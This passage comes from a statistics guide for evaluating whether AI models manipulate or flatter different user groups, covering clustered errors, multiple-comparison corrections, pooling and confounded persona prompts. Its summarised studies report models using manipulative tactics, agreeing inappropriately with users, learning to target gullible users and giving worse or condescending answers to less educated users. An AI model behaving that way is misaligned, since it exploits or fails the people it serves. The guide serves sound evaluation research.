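Repeated conversations with the same persona add less information when the intraclass correlation (ICC) is higher. The ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between personas. If a model manipulates in 30% of conversations on average, an ICC of 0.2 means that the true rates for individual personas typically differ from 30% by about 20 percentage points. With *m* conversations per persona, the variance of the average is 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC times what it would be if all the conversations were independent. This factor is called the design effect, and dividing the total number of conversations by it gives the effective sample size.

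| Personas | Conversations per persona | Total conversations | Design effect (ICC = 0.2) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 10.8 | 19 |
| 4 | 500 | 2,000 | 100.8 | 20 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 1.8 | 111 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1.0 | 200 |

Four personas with 50 conversations each give about as much information as 19 independent conversations. Running ten times as many conversations with the same personas adds the equivalent of fewer than two more, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of personas divided by the ICC. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether models encourage users to become attached to them, uses only four personas and runs each conversation set-up five times. *CompanionBench* (2026), which tests models as emotional companions, has 500 personas and ranks models within a subgroup only if the subgroup is large enough. The smallest such subgroup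 has 19 personas.

With only one persona per group, the evaluator cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of the persona. Suppose a model manipulates a retired teacher in 45% of 500 conversations and a young electrician in 30% of 500. The difference is five standard errors from zero if each conversation is treated as an independent observation. But if the rates for personas of the same age have a standard deviation of 20 points, two personas of the same age will differ by more than 15 points about 60% of the time. The result shows that the model treats these two personas differently, but the difference may have nothing to do with age, and more conversations with the same two personas cannot show whether it does.

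### Analysing repeated conversations

The simplest correction is to calculate clustered standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a model's average score on *n* questions that come in related groups:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/*n*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)

*sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the scores of two different items in the same cluster, *s̄* is the overall average, and the sum runs over all such ordered pairs. If conversations with the same persona tend to score above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows, whereas unrelated scores give products that roughly cancel out. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

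Evaluators can recover much of the lost precision by comparing groups on the same scenarios. Some scenarios produce more manipulation whoever the user is, and this shared variation cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one group's score from the other's within each scenario. If the scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half.) For an interaction, the evaluator runs each scenario in all four cells, calculates the difference between the two treatment effects for each scenario, and calculates the standard error from the spread of those differences.

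Researchers can also pair personas by writing each one in two versions that differ in a single trait. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, uses this design with 100 pairs. Changing a persona's education shifted its answers by up to 0.59 standard deviations, well above 0.28, the smallest shift that 100 pairs can detect in a single test. Changing its gender shifted them by 0.12, which would take about 540 pairs to detect, and the audit reports this result as only a hint about the direction.

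When every persona meets every scenario, conversations are related in two ways at once. A mixed-effects model can represent both:

outcome = *β*₀ + *β*₁ group + *β*₂ arm + *β*₃ (group × arm) + *u*(persona) + *v*(scenario) + error

The coefficient *β*₃ is the interaction. *u* and *v* are random effects, so the model treats the personas and scenarios as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. If every persona appears in both arms, *u* cancels out of the treatment effect, and the evaluator must also let the arm's effect vary by persona. Omitting that term amounts to assuming that all personas in a group respond equally to persuasion, and the confidence interval for *β*₃ will be too narrow.

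The same way of dividing up the variance shows whether to add personas or conversations. Suppose an evaluator compares the manipulation rates of two groups, personas within a group have a standard deviation of 10 points, and all other variation has a standard deviation of 45 points. With two personas per group and 50 conversations each, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 11.9 points. Doubling the conversations per persona reduces it to 11.0, while doubling the personas instead reduces it to 8.4. Both options use 200 conversations per group. Splitting those 200 among 20 personas, with 10 conversations each, reduces the standard error to 5.5.

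### Confidence intervals for small samples

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations are approximately normally distributed. With few observations, the interval can be badly wrong. If a model manipulates a persona in 0 of 20 conversations, the usual standard error is √(0 × 1/20) = 0, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 observations.

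For a single percentage, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval includes every true rate that the observed result would not reject, using the standard error that each candidate rate implies. Its limits are

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p̂* is the observed share and *z* is 1.96. For 0 out of 20 it runs from 0% to 16%. The Bayesian version starts by treating all rates as equally likely. After *s* manipulative conversations out of *n*, the plausible rates follow a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*) distribution, and the middle 95% of it is the interval. It also reaches about 16% here.

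The Bayesian method extends easily to an interaction. The evaluator draws a random rate from the Beta distribution for each of the four cells, calculates the difference between the two treatment effects, and repeats this several thousand times. Suppose 2 of 20 people in each control arm make a choice, compared with 5 of 20 in group A's persuasion arm and 9 of 20 in group B's. The observed interaction is 20 points, but the interval runs from roughly −15 to 52.

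These formulas still assume independent conversations. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions, neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave correct coverage in small samples, but a Bayesian model that included the clusters did. That test somewhat favoured the Bayesian model, whose assumptions matched the process that generated the data. In further tests with less favourable assumptions, its coverage was generally still no worse than the usual method's.

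### Planning the number of personas

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well an evaluator can predict the precision of a clustered evaluation before running it. In one experiment, each sample contained 100 school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score across samples was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

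Resampling whole templates, a standard remedy for clustered data, raised this to 85%. The method works poorly with few clusters because a small sample of templates gives a poor estimate of how much templates vary. When all the coding tasks came from a single software repository, its intervals never covered the true score, because every resample contained that same repository. An evaluation with two personas per group has much the same problem.

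Qiu's solution is to estimate the ICC from a pilot with at least 15 sources, or from earlier evaluations, and multiply the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. For the average success rate on single attempts, this brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated samples. Smaller pilots were unreliable. With six source questions, errors in the predicted standard deviation ranged from −38% to +20%. The ICC was 0.74 for the mathematics templates and 0.037 for the software repositories, so evaluators should not use a value from an unrelated benchmark. The 0.2 in the examples here may not be typical of personas either.

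The same calculation applies to personas. Suppose an evaluator wants 80% power to detect a 10-point difference in how often a model manipulates older and younger personas, the rates are near 50%, and a pilot gives an ICC of 0.2. If conversations were independent, the evaluator would need 392 per group. With 20 conversations per persona, the design effect is 4.8, so each group needs about 1,880 conversations across 94 personas. Even with unlimited conversations per persona, each group would need at least 78 personas (392 × 0.2).

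Pairing reduces the number of conversations needed. If the evaluator writes each persona in an older and a younger version, and the true rates of the two versions correlate at 0.8, then 32 pairs with 20 conversations per version are enough. That is 1,280 conversations in total instead of about 3,760. The correlation is a guess until a pilot measures it, and if it is 0.5, the evaluator will need 55 pairs.

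## How many of the differences found across many groups are chance?

A test with a 5% threshold has a 5% chance of giving a significant result when there is no true difference, however large the sample. Evaluations that report results by user group usually run many tests. A team that tests 8 traits against 4 outcomes for 3 models runs 96 tests of interaction. If no true differences exist, it should expect about 5 significant results (96 × 0.05 = 4.8). If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁹⁶, or 99%. Tests on the same participants are usually correlated, so false positives tend to occur together. This lowers the chance of getting at least one but leaves the expected number at 4.8.

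Many tests also go uncounted. A researcher who compares younger and older users has to choose an age cut-off. Suppose she tries cut-offs that put the youngest 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of participants in the younger group, and reports only the result with the smallest p-value. The four tests overlap heavily, but her chance of a false positive still rises from 5% to about 15%. Merging two levels of education or dropping a small country has the same effect. Running only one test does too, if she looked at the data before choosing the cut-off.

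### Aspirin and star signs

In 1988 the ISIS-2 researchers, who had tested aspirin in about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, divided their patients by star sign to show how unreliable subgroup results can be. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) reports that 804 of 8,587 patients in the aspirin group died of vascular causes within a month, against 1,016 of 8,600 in the other group. Among patients born under Libra or Gemini, 150 died with aspirin and 147 without it. Under the other ten signs, 654 died with aspirin and 869 without it, and among Capricorns aspirin appeared to halve mortality.

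Even a test of interaction would not have exposed the error. Comparing Libra and Gemini with the other signs gives a p-value below 0.02, if the two arms were about the same size within each sign. But that calculation assumes the researchers chose the two signs in advance, when they actually picked the two least promising of the twelve after seeing the results, from 66 possible pairs.

Subgroup results for traits more plausible than star signs have changed medical practice. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin for preventing strokes in 585 patients who had had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. Only 179 were women, and the subgroup analysis suggested that aspirin did not help them. The US Food and Drug Administration approved this use of aspirin for men only, and did not include women until 1998.

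### Four ways to correct a set of p-values

Suppose an evaluator tests whether six traits moderate a model's effect. The table shows invented p-values before and after each correction. A trait counts as significant if its corrected p-value is below 0.05.

| Trait | Raw | Bonferroni | Holm | Westfall-Young | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.024 |
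| Education | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.027 |
| Income | 0.020 | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.040 |
| Loneliness | 0.030 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.077 | 0.045 |
| Country | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Sex | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false positive in the whole set, at or below 5%. After the correction, only age remains significant.

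Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by 6, the next by 5, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match. Education now passes, because 0.009 × 5 = 0.045. Bonferroni's remaining advantage is that it easily gives matching confidence intervals. With six tests, the evaluator reports 99.2% intervals instead of 95% ones.

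Both methods allow for the worst case, in which the false positives never coincide. If older participants also tend to have lower incomes, the tests for age and income partly repeat each other, and a milder correction is enough. The Westfall-Young method estimates how much milder it can be. For interactions, one version fits a model in which no trait moderates the effect, shuffles the leftover errors among participants, and reruns all six tests on the shuffled data. Repeating this thousands of times shows how small the smallest p-value tends to be by chance. If it is at or below age's original p-value of 0.004 in 1.9% of shuffles, the corrected value for age is 0.019. The method then removes age and repeats the comparison for education with the remaining five tests. The values in the table assume moderately correlated traits, and in this case the method finds the same two results as Holm's.

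The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. It multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides by its rank from the smallest, so loneliness, in fourth place, gets 0.030 × 6/4 = 0.045. If a larger p-value gets a smaller corrected value, any smaller p-values with higher corrected values are lowered to match it. Four traits pass the correction. The method controls the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have common kinds of positive correlation.

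An evaluator who wants to state publicly that older people are more susceptible should use Holm or Westfall-Young, because a single false claim about a named group can do damage. Benjamini-Hochberg is better suited to choosing which traits to study again. It limits the expected share of false findings across the whole list, and that guarantee doesn't cover a single finding picked from it, such as a claim that lonely users are more susceptible.

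For a trait with many categories, such as ten countries, it makes sense to test whether the effect varies at all before comparing the 45 pairs. When Akbulut and colleagues compared experimental conditions, they ran pairwise tests, adjusted for multiple comparisons, only where an overall chi-squared test had found a difference.

Even a wide gap can be non-significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), the success rates of five models ranged from 28.7% to 50.6% in one condition, yet no pairwise difference remained significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The paper notes that the models may still differ.

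### Six moderators of political persuasion

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested six moderators under unusually strict conditions. They preregistered all six and analysed only data collected after a fixed date, so none of it could have influenced the design. The 1,523 American participants each considered policy proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, the researchers randomly assigned them to a three-minute conversation with a model or to no conversation, then asked whether they supported the proposal. The researchers told some models to argue for one side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally. The one-sided conversations moved attitudes 10.6 percentage points further than the natural ones, which had no detectable effect.

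Five of the moderators describe how receptive or resistant a person might be. The table shows the factor by which the persuasive effect, measured as an odds ratio, changed when a moderator was one standard deviation higher. A factor of 1 means no change. The brackets contain p-values, which the researchers corrected with Benjamini-Hochberg across the six moderators within each column.

| Moderator | All conversations | Natural | Steered |
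|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in language models | 1.04 (0.93) | 0.97 (0.89) | 1.20 (0.23) |
| Familiarity with them | 0.99 (0.93) | 0.99 (0.95) | 0.94 (0.68) |
| Belief that they are neutral | 0.96 (0.93) | 0.83 (0.08) | 1.26 (0.14) |
| Political interest | 1.04 (0.93) | 1.23 (0.08) | 0.76 (0.14) |
| Breadth of news sources | 1.01 (0.93) | 1.08 (0.64) | 0.89 (0.43) |

None of these results survived correction. Before correction, two moderators appeared to matter, though Aldahoul and colleagues treat both as noise. Greater political interest went with more persuasion in natural conversations (raw p = 0.038) and less in steered ones (p = 0.049). Belief in the models' neutrality showed the opposite pattern (p = 0.041 in natural conversations and p = 0.070 in steered ones). A researcher who had run only one condition could have reported that politically engaged people are more susceptible or less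 susceptible, depending on the condition.

The abstract's statement that familiarity, news consumption and political interest do not moderate the effects is too strong for steered conversations, because the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval runs from 0.69 to 1.27 for familiarity and from 0.93 to 1.55 for trust. Natural conversations had no average effect to moderate, so those results don't establish that these traits are irrelevant either.

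The sixth moderator was out-partisanship, meaning whether the model argued against the participant's own party. Across all conversations, people moved less when it did (factor 0.51, 95% interval 0.31 to 0.83), a difference of 6.1 percentage points. The researchers had predicted about equal movement whichever party's side the model took. The raw p-value was 0.006 and the corrected one 0.037, making this the only one of the 18 tests that was significant after correction. The effect was not significant after correction in natural conversations (0.082) or steered ones (0.140) separately. Because the result contradicts both the prediction and the pilot study, the researchers present it as a reversal that needs replication.

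Whether that result remains significant also depends on which tests are corrected together. If the researchers had corrected all 18 together, the p-value would have been about 0.11. Counting all 18 separately is arguably too strict, since the first column contains the same conversations as the other two. But researchers who decide which tests to group after seeing the results can often control whether a finding remains significant.

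### Why the most vulnerable group looks worse than it is

Corrections for multiple comparisons help an evaluator decide whether groups differ, but they don't fix exaggerated estimates. An evaluator who reports the highest result among the groups will, on average, overstate that group's true value, because groups reach the top partly by luck.

Suppose ten groups of 100 people all have a true rate of 30%. Each observed rate has a standard error of 4.6 points. On average, the highest of the ten observed rates is 1.54 standard errors above the true rate and the lowest is 1.54 below it. An evaluator will therefore typically see about 37% in the top group and 23% in the bottom group, a gap of 14 points. Testing those two groups as if they were the only ones gives a p-value of about 0.03. With ten groups, the gap between the top and bottom would have to exceed about 20 points to be statistically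 significant at the 5% level.

The problem is worse for susceptibility, because measuring it requires a control arm. If half of each group's 100 people are in the control arm and the rates stay near 30%, the largest and smallest of the ten estimated treatment effects will differ by about 28 points, even if the true effects are identical.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in six measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups, including the gap and the ratio between the best and worst groups. For the variance, they give an exact formula:

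expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

In the example with ten groups, the true variance is zero, but the expected observed variance is 4.6², or 21. Subtracting an estimate of the average squared standard error from the observed variance removes this bias.

Without that correction, dividing the same people into more groups makes a model look less fair, because each group is smaller and its result is noisier. Lum and colleagues give the example of a model tested across 15 age groups and 40 languages. If the true variation is the same for both and people are spread evenly across the groups, the measures will tend to show larger disparities by language than by age.

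Bootstrapping, a common way to calculate confidence intervals, makes the bias worse. It repeatedly resamples each group's data at random, with replacement, and recalculates the measure each time. The original data already contain sampling noise, and resampling adds a second layer. In simulations with 5,000 people in 100 groups with identical true performance, the 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even after one layer of noise was subtracted. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both layers. Their intervals contained the true variance at least 93% of the time in all four scenarios they tested, including two in which the groups really differed.

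The correction also changed a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict which people earned over $50,000. The share of high earners it correctly identified seemed to vary by both race and age, but the intervals for that variation excluded zero only before the correction.

### Partial pooling and structured regression

Partial pooling adjusts each group's own estimate by moving it towards the average, and moves it further if the group is small:

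pooled estimate = average + [*τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²)] × (observed rate − average)

Here *σ* is the standard error of the group's rate and *τ* is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups. Researchers can estimate *τ*² with the subtraction that Lum and colleagues use. So when the observed spread is no larger than chance would produce, every group's estimate moves all the way to the average.

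Suppose the average rate is 30%, *τ* is 5 points, and two groups each have an observed rate of 50%. For a group of 25 people, *σ* is about 9.2 points and the pooled estimate is 35%. For a group of 400, *σ* is about 2.3 points and the pooled estimate is 47%. Peto's advice for clinical trials is close to complete pooling. He recommends assuming that the overall proportional effect applies to each subgroup and giving little weight to the subgroup's own result.

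Simple partial pooling moves every group's estimate towards the same average, regardless of which traits the group shares with others. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses those shared traits. Its example is a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital. A test sample of 5,000 patients included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients.

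Their regression predicts each group's result from its age band, sex and ethnicity, from clinical features such as previous hospital visits, and from a separate term for that exact combination. The estimate for older Hispanic women therefore draws on data from other older patients, other Hispanic patients and other women. The method chooses the coefficients *θ* that minimise

Σ (predicted − observed)²/*σ*² + *λ* Σ |*θ*|

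The first sum penalises poor predictions, with less weight on noisy groups, and the second penalises large coefficients. If *λ* is zero, the regression reproduces the observed rates exactly, and if *λ* is very large, it gives every group the same estimate. The researchers choose *λ* by cross-validation, testing different values on data left out of the fit.

In repeated samples from a larger set of records, structured regression and simple pooling were both much more accurate than separate estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, where structured regression tended to do best. Structured regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

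Herlihy and colleagues also test whether a combination of traits has an effect beyond the separate effects of each trait. For example, a model's errors for older Hispanic women might be fully explained by its errors for older people, Hispanic people and women. To test this, they compare regressions with and without interaction terms. They found no detectable variation between groups in the share of returning patients that the model missed. They concluded that the sample was too small, not that the model worked equally well for everyone.

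These experiments used rates. The same methods can also estimate treatment effects, which are noisier, so the estimates will move further towards the average.

### When an algorithm searches for the groups

Researchers sometimes use an algorithm, such as a causal forest, to find the groups. A causal forest builds many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits participants in two, for example into those over 52 and everyone else, choosing the split where the treatment effect differs most between the two sides. The forest then averages the trees to predict how far persuasion would move someone with given traits.

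An algorithm that searches for large differences will find some even if everyone responds identically. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) points out that small groups are especially risky because they are hard to measure and easy to discover by chance. Using the same data to find a group and to test it exaggerates the evidence.

The usual remedy is sample splitting, which means finding the group in one half of the data and measuring its effect in the other. Suppose a model moves everyone by 10 points, and the algorithm selects the most affected of ten groups, each with 50 people per arm. With outcomes near 50%, the selected group's effect will average about 25 points in the half used to find it and 10 in the other half. Many causal forests do something similar inside each tree, using some participants to choose the splits and others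 to estimate the effects. That doesn't protect a researcher who then searches the finished forest for a striking group, so the group still needs testing on new people.

Splitting the data leaves only half of it for each step. Bi and colleagues add that splitting is awkward for clustering, which groups people by similarity, because researchers have to carry the clusters over from one half to the other, and a rare group may be missing from one half.

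Researchers can also use a forest without naming a new group. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment with personalised AI-generated scenarios about policy risks, summarises its forests by regressing the predicted effect on more than 15 moderators, including age, income and ideology. With two outcomes, a single comparison has over 30 coefficients, so one or two would be significant by chance. The paper rightly calls these estimates exploratory.

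### Could these methods hide a group that is really harmed?

All these methods reduce false alarms, but with manipulation, missing a harmed group may be the more serious error. A study with 80% power for a single test has only about 25% power for each test after a Bonferroni correction for 96 tests. Partial pooling can also hide harm. If the true and observed rates in a group of 25 are both 60%, the formula above gives an estimate of only 37%. Bi and colleagues warn that choosing the amount of pooling to optimise average accuracy can hide errors for a small subgroup. The harmed group may also be tiny, like the 2% of simulated users in the training experiments by Williams and colleagues.

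This is a good reason not to apply the methods mechanically, but the usual alternatives are no safer. Herlihy and colleagues note that evaluators tend to exclude small groups or merge them into a category such as "other", which can hide the harm completely. Pooling at least keeps each group in the results, but it works badly when a group is unlike the rest. If earlier evidence suggests that people in debt are easier to manipulate, the evaluator should include debt as a trait in the regression. The estimates for groups in debt will then move towards each other instead of towards the overall average.

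An evaluator with a strong reason to worry about one group can also name it in advance, predict the direction of the difference and test it separately at the 5% level. Peto considers a single prespecified analysis somewhat more credible than other subgroup results, but warns that protocols with several of them can still give badly wrong answers.

The threshold should also depend on the decision. If the next step is only another study, an evaluator can reasonably use Benjamini-Hochberg with a false discovery rate of 20%, because a false lead does little harm. The evaluator should also report the uncorrected estimate and its interval beside the pooled estimate. For 15 out of 25 people, the observed rate is 60% and the Wilson interval runs from 41% to 77%. That result is enough reason to recruit more people from the group, even if it was the most extreme of many groups. If 200 more people show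 the same rate, the group's pooled estimate rises from 37% to 52%.

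## Is the difference caused by the persona or by the way its prompt is written?

Even when a difference in results between two personas is too large to be chance, the trait the evaluator names may not be the cause. Every persona prompt also has a length, a tone and a topic, and it often mentions what the user knows or how the user feels. Any of these can change a model's behaviour. If they differ between the two personas, the evaluator can't separate their effects from the effect of the trait, a problem statisticians call confounding.

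### Two personas that differ in more than age

In an invented evaluation, a language model plays two users:

- Margaret is 74 and has lived alone since her husband died. She isn't good with computers. She asks whether to move her savings into an account that a salesman recommended.
- Dan is 29 and wants to know which of two phones to buy.

The tested model uses manipulative tactics in 42% of its conversations with Margaret and 24% of those with Dan, and the evaluator concludes that it manipulates older people more. Age is one possible explanation for the 18-point gap, and the table lists eight others.

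| What else differs | Margaret | Dan | How it could produce the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Savings | Phones | Money offers more openings for fear and false urgency |
| Outside pressure | A salesman has made a recommendation | None | The model may add to a push that has already begun |
| Emotional disclosure | Bereavement | None | Grief gives an emotional appeal something to work on |
| Isolation | Lives alone | Not stated | The model may present itself as her only adviser |
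| Stated expertise | Poor with computers | Not stated | The model may offer reassurance instead of reasons |
| Name and sex | Woman | Man | The model may treat women differently |
| Length | 30 words | 13 words | A longer description contains more to exploit |
| Tone and spelling | The simulator may make her hesitant | The simulator may make him brisk | The model may respond to the style of the messages |

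Several of these features have measurable effects of their own. In the customer-service experiment by Jiang and colleagues, changing one sentence about money or knowledge altered how a sales goal affected the replies. In the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, topic also affected inappropriate agreement. With no persona attached, the 14 models agreed inappropriately with 29.8% of messages about the user's view of themselves, compared with 16.6% of messages about facts.

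The user's apparent openness to disagreement made an even larger difference. Inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% for messages that signalled low openness and 14.0% for those that signalled high openness. Suppose roughly those rates apply at every age, but an evaluator writes 60% of the older personas and 30% of the younger ones as closed to disagreement. If the rest are written as open, the rate of inappropriate agreement will be about 26% with the older personas and 20% with the younger ones, even though age has no effect.

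Topic can even change which model looks most manipulative. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding) ranked six models by how often they manipulated in each of five settings, including bargaining, debate and sales. The rankings barely agreed (average rank correlation of 0.055), and the model that manipulated most in debate manipulated least in sales. Correlations based on six models are very noisy, but the result is a good reason not to give one persona a sales conversation and the other a debate.

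### When the prompt contains the answer

A design is circular if the evaluator writes the outcome into the persona and then measures it. Suppose the evaluator instructs the simulated Margaret to accept the assistant's advice, and she follows it in 85% of conversations. Dan has no such instruction and follows it in 40%. If Dan's rate rises to 84% when he receives the same instruction, almost all of the 45-point gap came from the instruction, and the experiment has measured how well the simulator follows its prompt rather than how older people respond to advice.

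Real persona prompts contain such instructions. Akbulut and colleagues wrote four personas to generate synthetic dialogues, combining high or low expertise with high or low resistance. One novice has "a tendency to accept its advice", while the other tends to challenge it. Akbulut and colleagues measured persuasive efficacy with human participants, so those results don't depend on these prompts. But if an evaluator compared only the accepting novice with the resistant expert, a finding that novices are more susceptible would reflect the instructions to accept or resist advice.

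Adjectives such as "trusting" or "easily led" have the same effect less visibly. A persona can safely include circumstances, such as debt or a recent bereavement, but not the response that the evaluator will measure.

A persona prompt can legitimately specify how the simulated user reacts when the study is measuring the tested model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues described some simulated users as gullible to find out whether a model would learn to target them. *UserSWE* (2026), an evaluation of coding assistants, fixes how its simulated users react to disagreement for a similar reason. It combines clear and vague descriptions of a software problem with four settings for the user's own diagnosis. Two of those settings open with the same mistaken diagnosis but let the user's later behaviour differ. The evaluator can then study how an assistant copes with a stubborn user, but cannot conclude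 anything about how stubborn real programmers are.

### No persona, the right persona and the wrong persona

Comparing a persona with no persona has another weakness, because the model may react to having any description of the user. A profile makes the prompt longer and may suggest that the developer wants a personalized answer.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with a deliberately mismatched persona. They had a language model write their test messages in the voices of 953 synthetic personas, each designed to tempt an assistant into agreeing with a dubious claim. One persona is a high-school student who has built a college application essay around an unsupported statistic and must submit it in three days. Each model answered every message under three conditions: with no profile, with a one-paragraph profile of the matching persona, and with the profile of someone as different as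 possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and race. The profile went into the system prompt, the developer's instructions that a model reads before the user's message.

| Comparison | Change in inappropriate agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Matched profile against none | +7.0 points | 6.5 to 7.4 |
| Mismatched profile against none | +0.3 points | −0.1 to 0.8 |
| Matched against mismatched profile | +6.6 points | 6.1 to 7.1 |

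The mismatched condition also includes a profile, but it describes the wrong person. If simply having a profile made models more agreeable, the mismatched one would have raised the rate too. It hardly did, so nearly all of the 7-point increase depends on the fit between the profile and the message.

The same comparison gave the opposite answer for conversation histories. About 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of the matched persona's earlier conversations raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 points, but a different persona's conversations raised it by 2.2 points. Without the mismatched condition, an evaluator might have attributed the first increase to the model having information about its user. Length doesn't explain the increases either, because a similar length of science, mathematics and coding questions lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points. The increases seem to come from the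 conversations being personal, regardless of whom they were about.

The experiment doesn't show which trait in a profile matters, or that any user group receives more inappropriate agreement than another. Each message was built around an attribute of its persona, such as expertise or political identity, so the matched profile confirms details the message relies on, while a mismatched profile may contradict them. If profiles in general raised agreement by 3 points and contradictions lowered it by 3, the mismatched condition would show no change. Testing a profile that neither supports nor contradicts the message would separate the two effects.

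The result may also be slightly circular, because some profiles describe people who dislike disagreement. Two judge models rated how strongly each profile signalled a wish for agreement. For each standard deviation increase in that rating, adding the profile raised the odds of inappropriate agreement by about 7% more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that this result is observational, but it suggests that such descriptions account for only a small part of the effect. They also expect smaller effects with real users, because synthetic personas express their preferences more clearly and consistently.

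### Worse answers for less educated users

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) studied the quality of answers rather than manipulation, but its design raises the same questions. The study varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B answered 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and 1,000 from science exams (SciQ). A short biography of the user preceded each question, except in a control condition.

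On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than in the control condition. The differences on SciQ were smaller, and for GPT-4 the drop for less educated users was not significant. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Claude refused to answer those users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% in the control condition, while the other two models refused them no more often than in the control condition. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, and in under 1% of its refusals to highly educated users.

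Country mattered mainly in combination with education. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences for highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China. Claude did worse for the Iranian users, but better than the control for both Chinese users and the American man. These better-than-control results show that adding a biography doesn't in itself lower accuracy.

The biographies conveyed more than the three traits. A language model wrote most of them, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies caricature users and may exaggerate the results. One of Claude's refusals referred to the user's "life experiences in your small village", so the model was responding to more than the user's schooling. The study had no placebo biography of similar length and style. It also had far more questions than biographies, so its significance tests can't show whether another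 biography of a less educated person would give the same result.

The study shows that these models could give worse answers to a user with a certain kind of biography. It is weaker evidence that low education was the cause, or that real users with little schooling received worse answers. The first version appeared in 2024, and the developers have since replaced all three models, so its figures may not describe current systems.

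### Crossing the attributes

The simplest remedy is to change one attribute at a time. For example, two personas can ask about the same savings account in the same words and differ only in age. This isolates the effect of age for that question, but age might have no effect when the user asks about phones.

A factorial design tests every combination of attributes. Suppose the evaluator reduces Margaret and Dan to an age and a topic each, and the two original combinations still give 42% and 24%. The evaluator then tests the two missing combinations.

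| Manipulation rate | Savings | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 74 | 42% | 26% |
| Aged 29 | 38% | 24% |

The effect of age is 4 points for savings and 2 points for phones, or 3 on average. The effect of topic is 16 points at age 74 and 14 at age 29, or 15 on average. The original comparison changed both at once, so its 18-point gap was the sum of the two average effects.

Crossing many attributes takes fewer conversations than it seems to. Eight attributes with two versions each make 256 combinations, and four conversations per combination make 1,024. Each conversation counts towards all eight estimates, so every attribute's average effect is a comparison of 512 conversations with another 512. Interactions between attributes are harder to estimate, as interactions generally are.

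The evaluator also has to check that the text contains what the design specifies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues crossed five topics, seven pressure tactics, two levels of stakes and three levels of openness, which gave 210 combinations. Two judge models rated one message from each combination without being given the assigned tactic. Both rated that tactic as clearly present in only 51.9% of the messages and as dominant in 23.3%. Among messages assigned hostility, both rated it as clearly present in 6.7%. A comparison of hostile and flattering users in that dataset would therefore partly reflect other differences, and the researchers rightly decline to treat the tactics as isolated causes. This does not affect their comparisons between profiles, because every condition uses the same messages.

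### Paraphrases and placebo personas

Even when two personas differ in only one attribute, the result may depend on the exact wording of their prompts. Researchers can account for this by writing several paraphrases of each persona and adding a random effect for wording to the mixed-effects model, alongside the terms for persona and scenario.
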